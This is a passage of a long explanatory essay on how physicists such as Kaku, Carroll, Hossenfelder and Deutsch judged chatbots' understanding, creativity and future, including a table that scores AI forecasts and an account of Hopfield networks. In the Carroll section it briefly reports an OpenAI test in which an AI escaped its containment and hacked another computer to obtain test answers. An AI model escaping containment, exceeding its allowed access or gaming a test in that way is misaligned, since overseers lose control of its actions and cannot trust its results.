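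Whether Kaku was right that chatbots only splice snippets together depends on how long the snippets are. If he meant whole sentences, he was wrong even about the chatbots of 2023. Sean Carroll (2023), a physicist and philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, describes asking ChatGPT for a philosophy course syllabus in *AI Thinks Different*, an episode of his podcast Mindscape. The first reading on the list was by Alex Rosenberg, a real philosopher, in the *Oxford Companion to Naturalism*, which does not exist, so ChatGPT could not have copied the reference from an existing text. If Kaku meant single words and short phrases, he was right, but every author also combines existing words and phrases.

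An unsolved problem makes a better test, since there is no solution to copy. The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Paul Erdős proposed an upper limit about 80 years ago. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026.

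Kaku was right that the chatbots of 2023 were unreliable. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, used ChatGPT many times a day and found it incredibly useful. But he told the investor Naval Ravikant, in *The Deutsch Files I*, that it was often very wrong and you could not rely on it "even slightly".

A language model that is often wrong may still have some ability to tell truth from fiction. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compared two of the company's models on short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% and got 26% wrong. If the newer model had declined at random, the share it answered correctly should have fallen by about half, but it fell only from 24% to 22%. So the model had some ability to tell which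 of its answers were likely to be false, though it still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

Models have since become much more accurate on hard questions. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions from many disciplines, was 8% in the paper that introduced it in January 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%. Some of the rise came from Claude's access to tools. Claude still missed about a quarter of the questions, but this is not an error rate for everyday use, because most people ask chatbots much easier things. Caution is still sensible, and Carroll says in Mindscape's *AMA August 2026* (2026) that he finds chatbots most useful on subjects where he knows enough to notice when they are wrong.

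### Hossenfelder and the Chinese room

Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist who makes popular science videos, had already changed her mind in 2023 about whether chatbots understand anything. Her answer went from "clearly not" to a limited yes, according to the video summary in TwinMind's *I believe chatbots understand part of what they say. Let me explain*.

She discussed the philosopher John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, in which someone who knows no Chinese sits in a windowless room and uses a rulebook to produce suitable replies to Chinese messages. People outside think somebody in the room understands Chinese, but the person is only following rules. Searle concluded that a computer running a program does not understand anything either. A standard objection is that the person is only one part of the system, so we should ask whether the person and the rulebook together understand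 Chinese. The objection has more force for a language model, because training, not a person, produced its rulebook, and researchers have to examine the network to find out what the rulebook contains.

Hossenfelder also compared a chatbot's understanding with our understanding of quantum mechanics. The comparison is helpful because physicists disagree about what a quantum state is, yet we say a student understands the theory if she can use it on problems she hasn't seen. By that standard, understanding comes in degrees and an examiner can measure it. A chatbot might then understand cooking fairly well and geometry badly, which describes the systems of 2023 better than a yes-or-no answer.

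### Carroll's test questions

In November 2023, Carroll made the most careful case against chatbots. He claimed that large language models "do not model the world", meaning that nothing inside them represents physical facts, such as that space has three dimensions. But he saw no obstacle in principle to a computer that thinks like a person, and he said that AI would matter at least as much as smartphones. He also said that he was no expert on AI and would change his mind if shown why he was wrong.

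Carroll's main reason was the way engineers train large language models. Training rewards a network for producing plausible text, and nobody teaches it to represent the world. A network might come to model the world anyway, if that were the best way to predict text, but Carroll thought this would be remarkable and saw no evidence that it had happened. He did not count good answers as evidence, because training produces plausible answers anyway. So he looked for questions that a network would get wrong if it relied on the usual associations between words.

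Carroll told ChatGPT that he had baked a pizza in a cast-iron skillet at 500 degrees "yesterday", and asked whether he would hurt himself by picking up the skillet with his bare hands. The skillet had had a day to cool, but the answer was a warning about severe burns. Carroll explains, convincingly, that texts mentioning skillets, bare hands and 500 degrees usually contain warnings about burns, and that the word "yesterday" was not enough to outweigh that.

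Carroll gave his next question to GPT-4, a more advanced model. He asked whether the product of two integers is more likely to be prime as the numbers grow larger. His own answer was that the chance is always zero, since a product of two whole numbers greater than one is never prime. GPT-4's answer was that the chance is small and gets smaller, which is correct for the question he asked because he had not excluded the number one. Among the 100 ordered pairs of numbers from 1 to 10, eight have a prime product, such as 1 × 7. Among the 10,000 pairs from 1 to 100, only 50 do, so the chance falls from 8% to 0.5%. But GPT-4 then contradicted itself. It correctly stated that two integers greater than one cannot have a prime product, and then concluded that their product is "almost always" not prime.

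One of Carroll's listeners put a reworded question to GPT-4 that excluded the number one, and posted the reply under the episode. The reply was better, since it stated that such a product can never be prime. Its explanation, that every such product has at least four divisors, was slightly wrong, because 2 × 2 has only three.

Carroll's favourite question was about chess on a board whose opposite edges join, so that a piece can move off one side and reappear on the other. He asked GPT-4 whether white or black would generally win. The two kings start next to each other on this board, and Carroll said that white obviously wins by taking the black king on the first move. GPT-4 produced several paragraphs about strategy and the advantage of moving first, but did not mention that the kings were adjacent.

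That was a bad failure, but Carroll's own answer breaks the rules of chess, which don't allow capturing a king. As one listener pointed out, white starts in check from three black pieces and has no legal way out, so black has already won. Another thought the position was illegal and the game made no sense. Carroll certainly has a mental model of a chessboard, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that someone lacks one. He also said programs such as AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, run through combinations of moves without any overall feeling for a position. But AlphaGo has a network that estimates who is winning from the position alone.

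Carroll also tested ChatGPT on Sleeping Beauty, a philosophical puzzle about probability. It recognised a lightly disguised version but not one that involved quantum mechanics and transporter machines. Carroll called this a tiny amount of evidence. He was right, since a student might also solve a puzzle without recognising it, or fail to recognise it among so many added details.

The answers show that the models of 2023 did badly on unfamiliar versions of familiar questions, but not whether the models had an incomplete picture of the world or none at all.

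### Looking inside the networks

Researchers can look for a model of the world more directly, by examining a network's internal activity. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from games of Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Even so, a second program could work out from the network's activity which discs were where. When the researchers altered that activity to represent a different position, the network mostly predicted moves that were legal in the new position, so it was using the representation to choose moves.

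Tegmark, whom Carroll did not mention, found something similar in language models trained on ordinary text. He and Wes Gurnee reported in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) that a simple formula could extract the approximate latitude and longitude of cities from a model's activity. *Against LLM Reductionism* used such evidence to argue that calling these systems "just" autocomplete is misleading.

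Both studies came out before Carroll's episode. He told listeners that researchers disagreed about world models, and he linked to technical papers, but he went too far in saying it was "clearly not true" that language models have them. He was also wrong to treat the training method as a reason to expect no such model. A system can predict text about cities more easily if it has worked out where the cities are, so training on text can reward modelling the world. But a network that represents a map may represent nothing useful about a cooling skillet, so these findings are compatible with all of GPT-4's mistakes.

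### Carroll changes his mind

Carroll revised his view on 10 August 2026, in an episode with Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan. Carroll (2026), in *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins*, says the conversation "shifted my credences in important ways". He found it persuasive that language models have rediscovered some human ways of thinking. In 2023 he had said nearly the opposite, that the great discovery was how easily a machine could sound human without thinking like a human.

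He had found it telling that chatbots could not count the Rs in "strawberry", a mistake he thought no human would make. Sripada replied that language models don't normally work with letters. Their input consists of tokens, chunks of text that are often whole words, so it mostly lacks information about spelling.

Sripada also listed human quirks that the models share. People remember the first and last words on a list better than those in the middle, and models make more use of the first and last words in a prompt. People and models both have trouble with "The horse raced past the barn fell", in which "raced" looks like the main verb until the last word. People spot a green L among red Ls at once but take longer when green Ts are added, and models that accept images show the same effect.

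Shared quirks are suggestive, but they might have different causes. A network could favour the start of a list because of how its parts connect, which has nothing to do with human memory. Sripada himself said that comparing outputs would be of limited use. His best example came from Anthropic's study of how a model writes rhymes, which showed that a model producing one word at a time can still choose a later word first and write towards it. Given a line that ended in "grab it", the model had activated "rabbit" before it wrote the first word of the next line. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed that activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

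Carroll still distinguishes thinking from consciousness. A week before the Sripada episode, a listener asked him about an Anthropic paper on "J-space", a small set of internal patterns that lets a model work with a concept without writing it down. The paper suggested that this might amount to access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and report, whether or not there is any experience. Carroll said it was "pretty clear" that the models did not have access consciousness, although he had not read the paper in detail. He compared the claim to believing that a photocopier is alive because it copied a page with "I'm alive" on it. That is a good reply to someone who relies on a chatbot's statements about itself, but the paper relied on measurements of internal activity.

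Carroll has partly changed his tone on danger. In 2023 he argued that chatbots have no feelings or values. He said that ChatGPT doesn't get annoyed if nobody types anything, and that a machine told to make paper clips is following an instruction rather than valuing paper clips. So he thought it was not very useful to worry much about human extinction. But Bostrom's argument about a machine that calculates pi applies to any system that pursues a goal, whether or not we call the goal a value. By August 2026 Carroll was calling AI "very, very, very dangerous", though he blamed human stupidity. He was discussing an OpenAI test in which an AI had escaped its containment and hacked into another computer to find the answers, after OpenAI had turned off some safeguards. Turning them off made the escape possible, but it does not explain why the AI tried to escape.

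### Deutsch on creativity and explanation

Deutsch, like Carroll, thinks a computer could have a mind, and he expects such a machine to be a person with rights. But in his conversation with Ravikant, apparently late in 2023, he said that ChatGPT was no step towards this and had no understanding. He admitted that he had expected a chatbot this good to take decades.

Deutsch's everyday evidence was weak. He had asked ChatGPT for a picture of Socrates among his friends, and then for a taller Plato with a wrestler's build. The new picture showed a muscular Plato without a shirt, and he was still shirtless after several requests to clothe him. Deutsch thought even the worst human artist would have understood. But ChatGPT was passing his requests to DALL-E, a separate image generator, so the failure is little evidence of what the language model had understood.

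Deutsch's deeper argument is that a creative person guesses at an explanation, criticises it, and uses its failures to make a better guess. In *The Deutsch Files III* (Naval, 2024), he contrasts this with evolution, in which only small changes are possible and every intermediate animal must survive. An engineer can suggest a new kind of tail for an aircraft in one sentence, and a colleague can criticise the idea before anyone builds it. Changing the tail little by little would probably produce a series of aircraft that cannot fly. Deutsch accepts that new ideas combine old ones but denies that they are *just* combinations, since our ancestors who banged rocks together did not already have the idea of a skyscraper.

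He said in 2023 that existing systems could not use a failed guess to make a better one. This was roughly true of chatbots at the time, which usually wrote their answers straight through. Later models first write out intermediate steps that the user may never see, and Sripada describes how they divide a problem into parts and hand some of them to other copies of themselves. This gives them a chance to notice a mistake and try something else.

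Deutsch had a more general reason for thinking chatbots could not be creative. He holds that nobody can define creativity, because a system built to the definition could never go beyond it. A system that knew only the axioms of arithmetic, he said, could never produce Gödel's theorem, since the proof involves stepping outside the system. This is mistaken, because the axioms of Peano Arithmetic are enough to prove the theorem. Deutsch might answer that such a system could not explain what the proof is about. But his argument would also exclude the thinking computer he believes in. Any program follows fixed rules, so that cannot be what disqualifies ChatGPT.

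He also told Ravikant, "If they prove the Riemann conjecture, then I'm wrong," but predicted that they would not prove it "or anything like it".

Two years later Deutsch agreed to another test. On 24 September 2025, according to Telecomlive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*, he joined a conversation in Berlin by video with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman asked him to imagine that a future GPT-8 had worked out quantum gravity, the theory physicists need to reconcile quantum mechanics with Einstein's account of gravity. Windows Central's *GPT-8 will be true AGI if it solves quantum gravity* quotes Altman as adding that the model could also explain how it did so and why it had decided to work on that problem. He asked whether this would count as artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether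 This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes."

Deutsch considers the story more important than the solution. He holds that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" and that science begins when somebody sees a problem, according to The Decoder's *true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

### What AI had proved by December 2026

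Mathematics is a good test of these claims because a computer can check a proof. In August 2026, Schneier on Security could still argue that AI was far less capable than experienced mathematicians. OpenAI had just published ten new results, but Anthropic had published only an attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. That judgment was out of date within months. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on 20 November.

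On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had interested him since he was a student. The hypothesis puts a tight limit on the error in a formula that estimates how many primes lie below any given number. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one in which two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

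The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that people must also check that the statement proved in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis. Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it, and two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the result the next day.

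Deutsch's prediction was therefore wrong, even though a mathematician guided Claude. When two people write a proof together, we don't deny the creativity of the one who had a crucial idea. It is also hard to see how a system with no understanding of mathematics could have supplied that idea for a problem that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve.

Deutsch's demand for an explanation has held up better. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to turn the proof into ordinary prose and got more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". We know that the hypothesis is true, but nobody can yet explain why. Alpöge also chose the problem, so the proof would not meet the standard that Deutsch accepted in Berlin more than a year earlier. Deutsch could therefore apply that standard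 now without changing his criteria.

Some AI proofs are readable, however. Earlier in November, a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. Aaronson, the computer scientist who criticised integrated information theory, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. The Riemann proof may be difficult more because of its length than because a machine co-wrote it.

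Some mathematicians think proof is secondary to understanding. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work, whose real product is human understanding. Carroll similarly said in August 2026 that being told an answer is different from appreciating how to get there. Both are right about why people do mathematics, and machines cannot understand it for us. But this does not limit what machines can prove or what they might themselves understand.

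Carroll and Deutsch still agree that AI lacks the ability to come up with profound new problems. Carroll said that language models were very bad at this and might always be. In his own research, the hard part is working out which equations to solve, and he found them no good at that "at all", though he added that he did not use them enough to compare one with another. The famous proofs of 2026 don't contradict him, because people such as Riemann and Erdős had posed the problems. But they don't support him much either, since AI companies have an obvious reason to choose famous problems. A fairer test would be to have AI systems propose new questions, mix these with questions from mathematicians, and see which ones other researchers were still working on several years later.

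## How the AI forecasts of physicist futurists have turned out

Deutsch predicted, without giving a deadline, that language models would not prove the Riemann hypothesis. Because he named a definite event, he was plainly wrong once it happened. Physicists' forecasts about AI are seldom this easy to judge. Kaku has made many, in two popular books about the technology of the coming century and in interviews over almost thirty years.

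### How to score a forecast

A forecast is too vague to score unless it names an event that both sides of an argument would recognise and a date by which it should happen. Once the date has passed, the forecast is right or wrong. Until then it is usually not yet due, though some forecasts fail early. For example, a forecast that computers will still manage only simple English in 2050 has effectively failed as soon as one manages more.

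Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, give examples of both clear and vague predictions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test by being mistaken for a human in conversation, a prediction anyone can check. Another writer predicted an "Omega point" in 2040, but a reader has to study his paper to find out what would count as one. Armstrong and Sotala recommend looking for the checkable part of a vague claim, without making it stronger because we dislike the claim or weaker because we like it.

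Checking a forecast also requires a public outcome. Amodei's 2023 forecast of the cost of training the most expensive models included amounts and years, but companies seldom publish what they spend on training, so outsiders can only estimate how close he came.

### Kaku's record

In *Visions* (1997), Kaku divided the future into three periods: up to 2020, 2020 to 2050, and 2050 to 2100. He was most confident about the first because he could extrapolate from Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles about every 18 months. At that rate, it would grow about 40,000-fold between 1997 and 2020. Soon afterwards he wrote an article in The Independent, *Computers with no common sense*, to rebut AI researchers who expected robots to surpass people by 2050.

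Kaku's second book, *Physics of the Future*, came out in 2011. He explained its forecasts that April in The Christian Science Monitor's *Is this sci fi*, and a year later in a Wall Street Journal interview, which the speakers' agency Speakers Corner summarised in *Michio Kaku Predicts Driverless cars and Synthetic Organs* (2012). The 2018 forecast below comes from Creighton's *Powerful predictions for the future from a leading physicist*, and the 2023 one from Hetzner's report in Fortune. Hawking made his forecast at a London conference in May 2015.

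| Forecast | Made | Due | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation software copes without pauses between words | 1997 | 2005 | Right |
| Microprocessors are as cheap and plentiful as scrap paper | 1997 | 2020 | Roughly right |
| People speak to their appliances, which answer | 1997 | 2020 | Right |
| The age of silicon chips ends | 1997 | 2020 | Wrong |
| Robots on sale have common sense, understand language, handle objects and learn from mistakes | 1997 | 2020–2050 | Not yet due |
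| Robots gain "a degree" of self-awareness | 1997 | 2050–2100 | Too vague |
| People talk to computers in a simple, stylised English | Late 1990s | 2050 | Wrong already |
| There are still no robot butlers or maids | Late 1990s | 2050 | Not yet due |
| Contact lenses connect people to the internet | 2011 | 2020 | Wrong |
| Robots rise from the intelligence of a cockroach to that of a cat, dog or monkey | 2011 | "Eventually" | Too vague |
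| Robots need a chip to stop them rebelling | 2011 | About 2100 | Not yet due |
| Driverless cars arrive | 2012 | 2020 | Right on a small scale |
| The word "computer" vanishes from English | 2012 | 2020 | Wrong |
| Hawking: computers overtake humans | 2015 | 2115 | Not yet due |
| Superintelligent robots are still a hundred years away | 2018 | 2118 | Not yet due |
| Quantum computing overshadows chatbots | 2023 | None | Too vague |

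Some of these verdicts depend on how we read the forecast. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. This fulfils Kaku's forecast if he meant that such cars would exist, but not if he meant that people would own them. Swarajya's *A Futuristic Look at Science*, which looks back at *Visions*, credits him with predicting driverless cars and cheap chips.

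Kaku's forecasts were most accurate where an existing technology only had to get cheaper or faster. He said that having to pause between words when dictating was only a technical problem that more computing power would solve, and a program that accepted continuous speech went on sale that same year. Armstrong and Sotala would call this "grind", a kind of progress that comes from hard work and money and that people predict fairly well. They contrast it with progress that needs a new idea, and give a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of something nobody could put a date on.

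The forecast closest to Kaku's own field failed. He argued that by 2020 the parts of a chip would be about the size of molecules, where quantum effects would stop silicon transistors from working properly. The limit is real, and Moore's law has slowed, but engineers kept improving silicon chips by changing the shape of the transistor, and AI companies linked thousands of chips together. ("3-nanometre" is a brand name, and the transistors on those chips are considerably larger.) Kaku could predict from the laws of physics that silicon transistors would not shrink for ever, but not when engineers would run out of alternatives to shrinking them.

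Kaku's worst error about AI was to expect only stylised English from computers by 2050. He thought that giving a computer common sense would take hundreds of millions of rules, such as that water is wet or that mothers are older than their children. *Visions* describes a project called Cyc, whose staff had been typing in such rules since 1984. They once spent three months getting it to understand two short sentences, which said that Napoleon had died and that Wellington was saddened. Kaku's forecast assumed that this was the only way to give a computer common sense, and it would have been reasonable if that were true.

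Language models learned much of this knowledge from ordinary text, without anyone listing the rules. They can easily answer the questions Kaku used to show what computers lacked, such as how old Jane is if her twin Susan is twenty. *Visions* also said that after 2020 people might consult a computerised doctor or lawyer, and people began using chatbots this way early in the period. Kaku's date for this was good, but he was wrong to expect that programmers would write the rules.

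He was slow to notice the change. In November 2017, according to RSNA (2017), he told the Radiological Society of North America that robots could see lines and squares but could not recognise a table. By then neural networks had matched people on a standard test of naming the objects in photographs. His mistake about what AI could already do could have misled a radiologist who was deciding whether to learn about it. He also told the radiologists that "in the future" they would blink and be online. In 2011 he had expected this by 2020, but the later forecast had no date, so it can't be proved wrong.

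### The ladder from insect to monkey

Kaku has often ranked robots against animals. In 2011 he put them level with a cockroach. In 2018 he said that over the decades they would become as smart as a mouse, then a rat, a cat, a dog and a monkey. He said they might then become dangerous and even replace people near the end of the century.

We can't say which rung AI has reached, because a chatbot can explain a contract, which a mouse cannot, but it has no body, and robots still struggle to find their way through a strange house, as a mouse does. The ladder depends on machines acquiring abilities in roughly the order that animals did, and Kaku had already explained in *Visions* why they might not. He wrote that our ancestors needed to escape from predators but never needed to multiply five-digit numbers, so the first kind of task is easy for us and the second is easy for computers. The same reasoning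 suggests that a machine could do advanced mathematics long before it could move through a tree as well as a monkey, and this has now happened.

The ladder also shows why it helps to check a forecaster's own words. The page *Michio Kaku* on Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed predictions, attributes to him a 2011 forecast that robots would be as intelligent as a mouse by 2020 and a dog by 2030, and marks it as incorrect. But when he discussed the book with the Christian Science Monitor that year, he gave no date for any animal, and his only date for robots was about 2100. Anyone who relied on the website would count the forecast as a clear miss, although his own statement was too vague to score.

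### A hundred years, twice

Hawking said in 2015 that computers would overtake humans within a hundred years, and Kaku said in 2018 that robots with superintelligence were a hundred years off. Hawking gave a latest date, while Kaku estimated the date itself, so if such machines appear in 2060, Hawking will have been right and Kaku wrong. Kaku was also inconsistent within one article, since "near the end of the century" is only about 80 years from 2018.

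Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock was struck in the 1980s by how fundamentally highly respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going and what would happen next, which raised the question of what made them experts. When two famous physicists disagree in this way about the date of an advance in AI, the physics training they share can't be a reliable guide to it.

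Hawking's forecast is less likely to be proved wrong than Kaku's, but it is also less informative. It would come true whether computers overtook us next year or in 2114, so a government could not plan around it. Kaku meant to reassure people when he said that he wasn't worried about superintelligent robots and that the only immediate danger was military drones that choose their own targets. By December 2025 he was calling AI a double-edged sword, equal parts threat and opportunity, according to *Artificial Intelligence* on his official website. This is a change of tone rather than a new forecast, because he gave no date.

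### Quantum computing against chatbots

When Kaku called chatbots tape recorders in 2023, he wanted people to pay attention to quantum computers instead. The strongest version of the comparison, that chatbots are nothing beside what quantum computing will bring, is Hetzner's paraphrase, not a quotation. Kaku had long held a similar view. He argued in an article for the Independent that once silicon failed, computing would depend on speculative replacements, and that the quantum computer was the ultimate one. He joked that humanity was safe from its robots unless physicists managed to build a quantum computer.

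Kaku's forecast would have been wrong if it was about the next few years. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*), and no quantum-computing company earned anything comparable. Kaku could answer that he never said when the revolution would come, but without a date the forecast is hard to test.

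His explanation of why quantum computers will be so powerful is also misleading. He asked viewers to imagine a mouse in a maze. An ordinary computer has to work through the possible paths one at a time, he said, whereas a quantum computer "instantly analyzes all possible trajectories simultaneously". Twenty qubits, the quantum versions of bits, can be in a superposition of about a million combinations of 0 and 1, but anyone who reads them gets only one combination, at random. To be useful, a quantum program has to make the wrong answers cancel out and the right one grow stronger, as waves do when they meet.

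If exactly one of a million paths leads out of a maze and there are no other clues, an ordinary computer has to try about 500,000 of them on average. The best possible quantum method takes about 800 steps, which is much faster but far from instant. Quantum computers promise much larger speedups on a few kinds of problem, such as factoring big numbers and simulating molecules, but nobody has shown that producing good text is one of them. So even if the technology does all that physicists hope, it may have little effect on whether people use chatbots.

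### How other forecasters did

Armstrong and Sotala, whose study Brooks had cited, collected 95 predictions made since 1950 of when AI would reach human level. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range. The predicted years were often fifty years apart. About a third of the predictions were for 16 to 25 years after they were made, including 21 of the 62 attributed to experts and 13 of the 33 attributed to non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the two groups' predictions were indistinguishable.

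This conclusion turned out to depend on a mistake in reading a spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column in question recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, and not whether the person making it was an expert. Brooks, Kurzweil and Good each appear on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again:

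| Who made the prediction | Share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years | Share predicting it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though the numbers in each are small. The figures don't show which group is most accurate, because most of the predicted dates had not arrived. People who expect general AI soon are also more likely to choose it as a career, so its researchers may have been optimistic before they became experts. By Armstrong's midpoint rule, Kaku's 1997 forecast of "true artificial intelligence" would count as 2035. That is 38 years ahead, which makes him more cautious than most futurists.

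Armstrong and Sotala also wrote that physicists, however distinguished, will generally be no more accurate than anyone else about AI. They based this on research on expertise in general and did not test physicists separately, but the research gives good reason to believe it. Experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Anyone who predicts human-level AI, including an AI researcher, may wait decades to find out. A later paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), found experts generally overconfident and recommended explicit models over expert judgment.

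Forecasts for the next year or two can be checked sooner. Todd, a writer on AI and careers, scored 18 months of them in October 2026 and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months.

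Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he guessed that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score passed that within months and had reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Most AI researchers would therefore have made the same mistake as Deutsch about the Riemann hypothesis.

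Todd's results are limited mostly to test scores and revenue. On employment and economic growth, most forecasters were right to expect little change so far. The errors are also not independent. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. It did, which made thousands of forecasts too low at once. Over a different 18 months, the cautious forecasters could have been right.

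### Are the errors peculiar to physicists?

Many people who knew far more about AI than Kaku also underestimated language models. Some of his errors may have come from the experts he consulted. He interviewed more than 300 scientists and thinkers for *Physics of the Future*, according to Gershenfeld's (2011) review in Physics Today, and *Visions* often reports what "scientists expect". *Forecaster fails to detect any clouds*, the Times Higher Education review of *Visions*, pointed out that pooling expert opinion was not a new method. It also classed Kaku with the futurologists who concentrate on gadgets, and said that this focus seems to tempt them into the most incautious predictions. Kaku's forecast about contact lenses is an example.

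But in the Independent, Kaku contradicted the experts instead of reporting their views. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University expected robots to be more intelligent than people by 2050, and he answered "as a physicist" that they had forgotten the laws of physics. Their forecast has another 24 years to run and may still fail, particularly if it includes physical tasks such as housework. But their optimism about how well computers would handle language has proved much closer to the truth than his forecast of simple, stylised English.

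His physics background seems to have shaped where he looked for obstacles. He expected the size of transistors, and later quantum computers, to decide the future of AI. Both are natural things for a physicist to watch, but the decisive change was a better way of training software on existing chips. This is a pattern in one man's forecasts, and Hawking's single date does not show whether other physicists share it.

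### The trouble with scoring famous forecasts

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's scorecard of what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI, gives a different picture from Todd's. Five of the predictions had come due by August 2026. The only correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four predicted faster progress than occurred, including Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

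Both scorecards can be right because they draw on forecasts selected in different ways. Journalists repeat startling forecasts, which for AI usually means those with early dates. Most of Todd's figures come from surveys and a forecasting panel, in which many people answered the same questions, including people whose answers would not have made the news. A reader of the Ledger alone would conclude that people expect too much of AI, but the surveys suggest the opposite.

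Even a single detailed forecast can get different scores, depending on how and when it is graded. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described almost month by month how AI might become superintelligent. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%, and by July new data had moved their preferred estimate to about the same figure. A scorecard that allows only hits and misses would count an event that arrives a few months late the same as one that never happens.

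Famous successes are just as unreliable as evidence of forecasting skill. If 64 people each guess the results of six coin tosses, on average one of them will get all six right by luck, and that person may then be sought out for more predictions. Testing whether physicists forecast AI well would require asking a large group of them, along with AI researchers and the public, the same questions about what will happen by specific dates, and recording the answers before the outcomes were known. Kaku and Hawking are not a representative sample of physicists, because people remember their forecasts for being bold and for who made them.

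## Which skills carry over from physics to AI

Kaku and Hawking judged AI from outside the field. Physicists who moved into it are a better test of what their training is worth, because other researchers could check their published equations and experiments. John Hopfield used the physics of magnets to explain how a network might store memories, and Jared Kaplan helped find the scaling laws of language models. Some of the advice in Kaplan's paper was wrong, but the mistake is useful evidence here because researchers later worked out its cause.

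### Hopfield's network

Hopfield began by studying how light behaves in crystals, then moved to biological molecules and later to the brain. He asked whether memory could emerge from many simple neurons, as magnetism emerges from many atoms. His example was a citation of a 1941 paper by Kramers and Wannier. A good memory should recall the whole citation from a fragment such as Wannier's name and the year, even if the name is misspelled as "Vannier".

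*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a model in which every neuron is either on or off and every pair of neurons has a weight. At random moments, each neuron adds up the weights linking it to the neurons that are on, then switches on if the total is positive and off if it is negative. To store a pattern, Hopfield raised the weight between any two neurons whose states match in that pattern and lowered it between any two whose states differ.

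The network's behaviour is easier to follow if s stands for a neuron's state and is +1 for on and −1 for off. Hopfield's key step was to give each overall state of the network an energy:

E = −Σ w_ij s_i s_j

The sum runs over all pairs of neurons, and w_ij is the weight between neurons i and j. Suppose four neurons store a single pattern, with a weight of +1 between neurons that match and −1 between neurons that differ. In the stored pattern, each of the six pairs contributes −1, so E is −6. If one neuron is in the wrong state, its three pairs contribute +1 each and E is 0. When that neuron next updates, all three of its inputs favor the correct state, so it switches back and E returns to −6. If a correct neuron updates first, it doesn't change, because two of its three inputs support its current state.

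As long as the weight from i to j equals the weight from j to i, no update can raise the energy. The network therefore settles into a state whose energy no single update can lower. If it starts close to a stored pattern, it usually ends up in that pattern and so completes the memory.

Physicists describe a magnet in the same way. In the Ising model, each atom is an arrow that points up or down, and E is the total energy of the interacting pairs. In an ordinary magnet, the energy is lowest when all the arrows line up. In a spin glass, some pairs have less energy when they line up and others when they point in opposite directions, so the material has many stable arrangements. Hopfield saw that his network was mathematically the same kind of system and that the stable arrangements could serve as memories.

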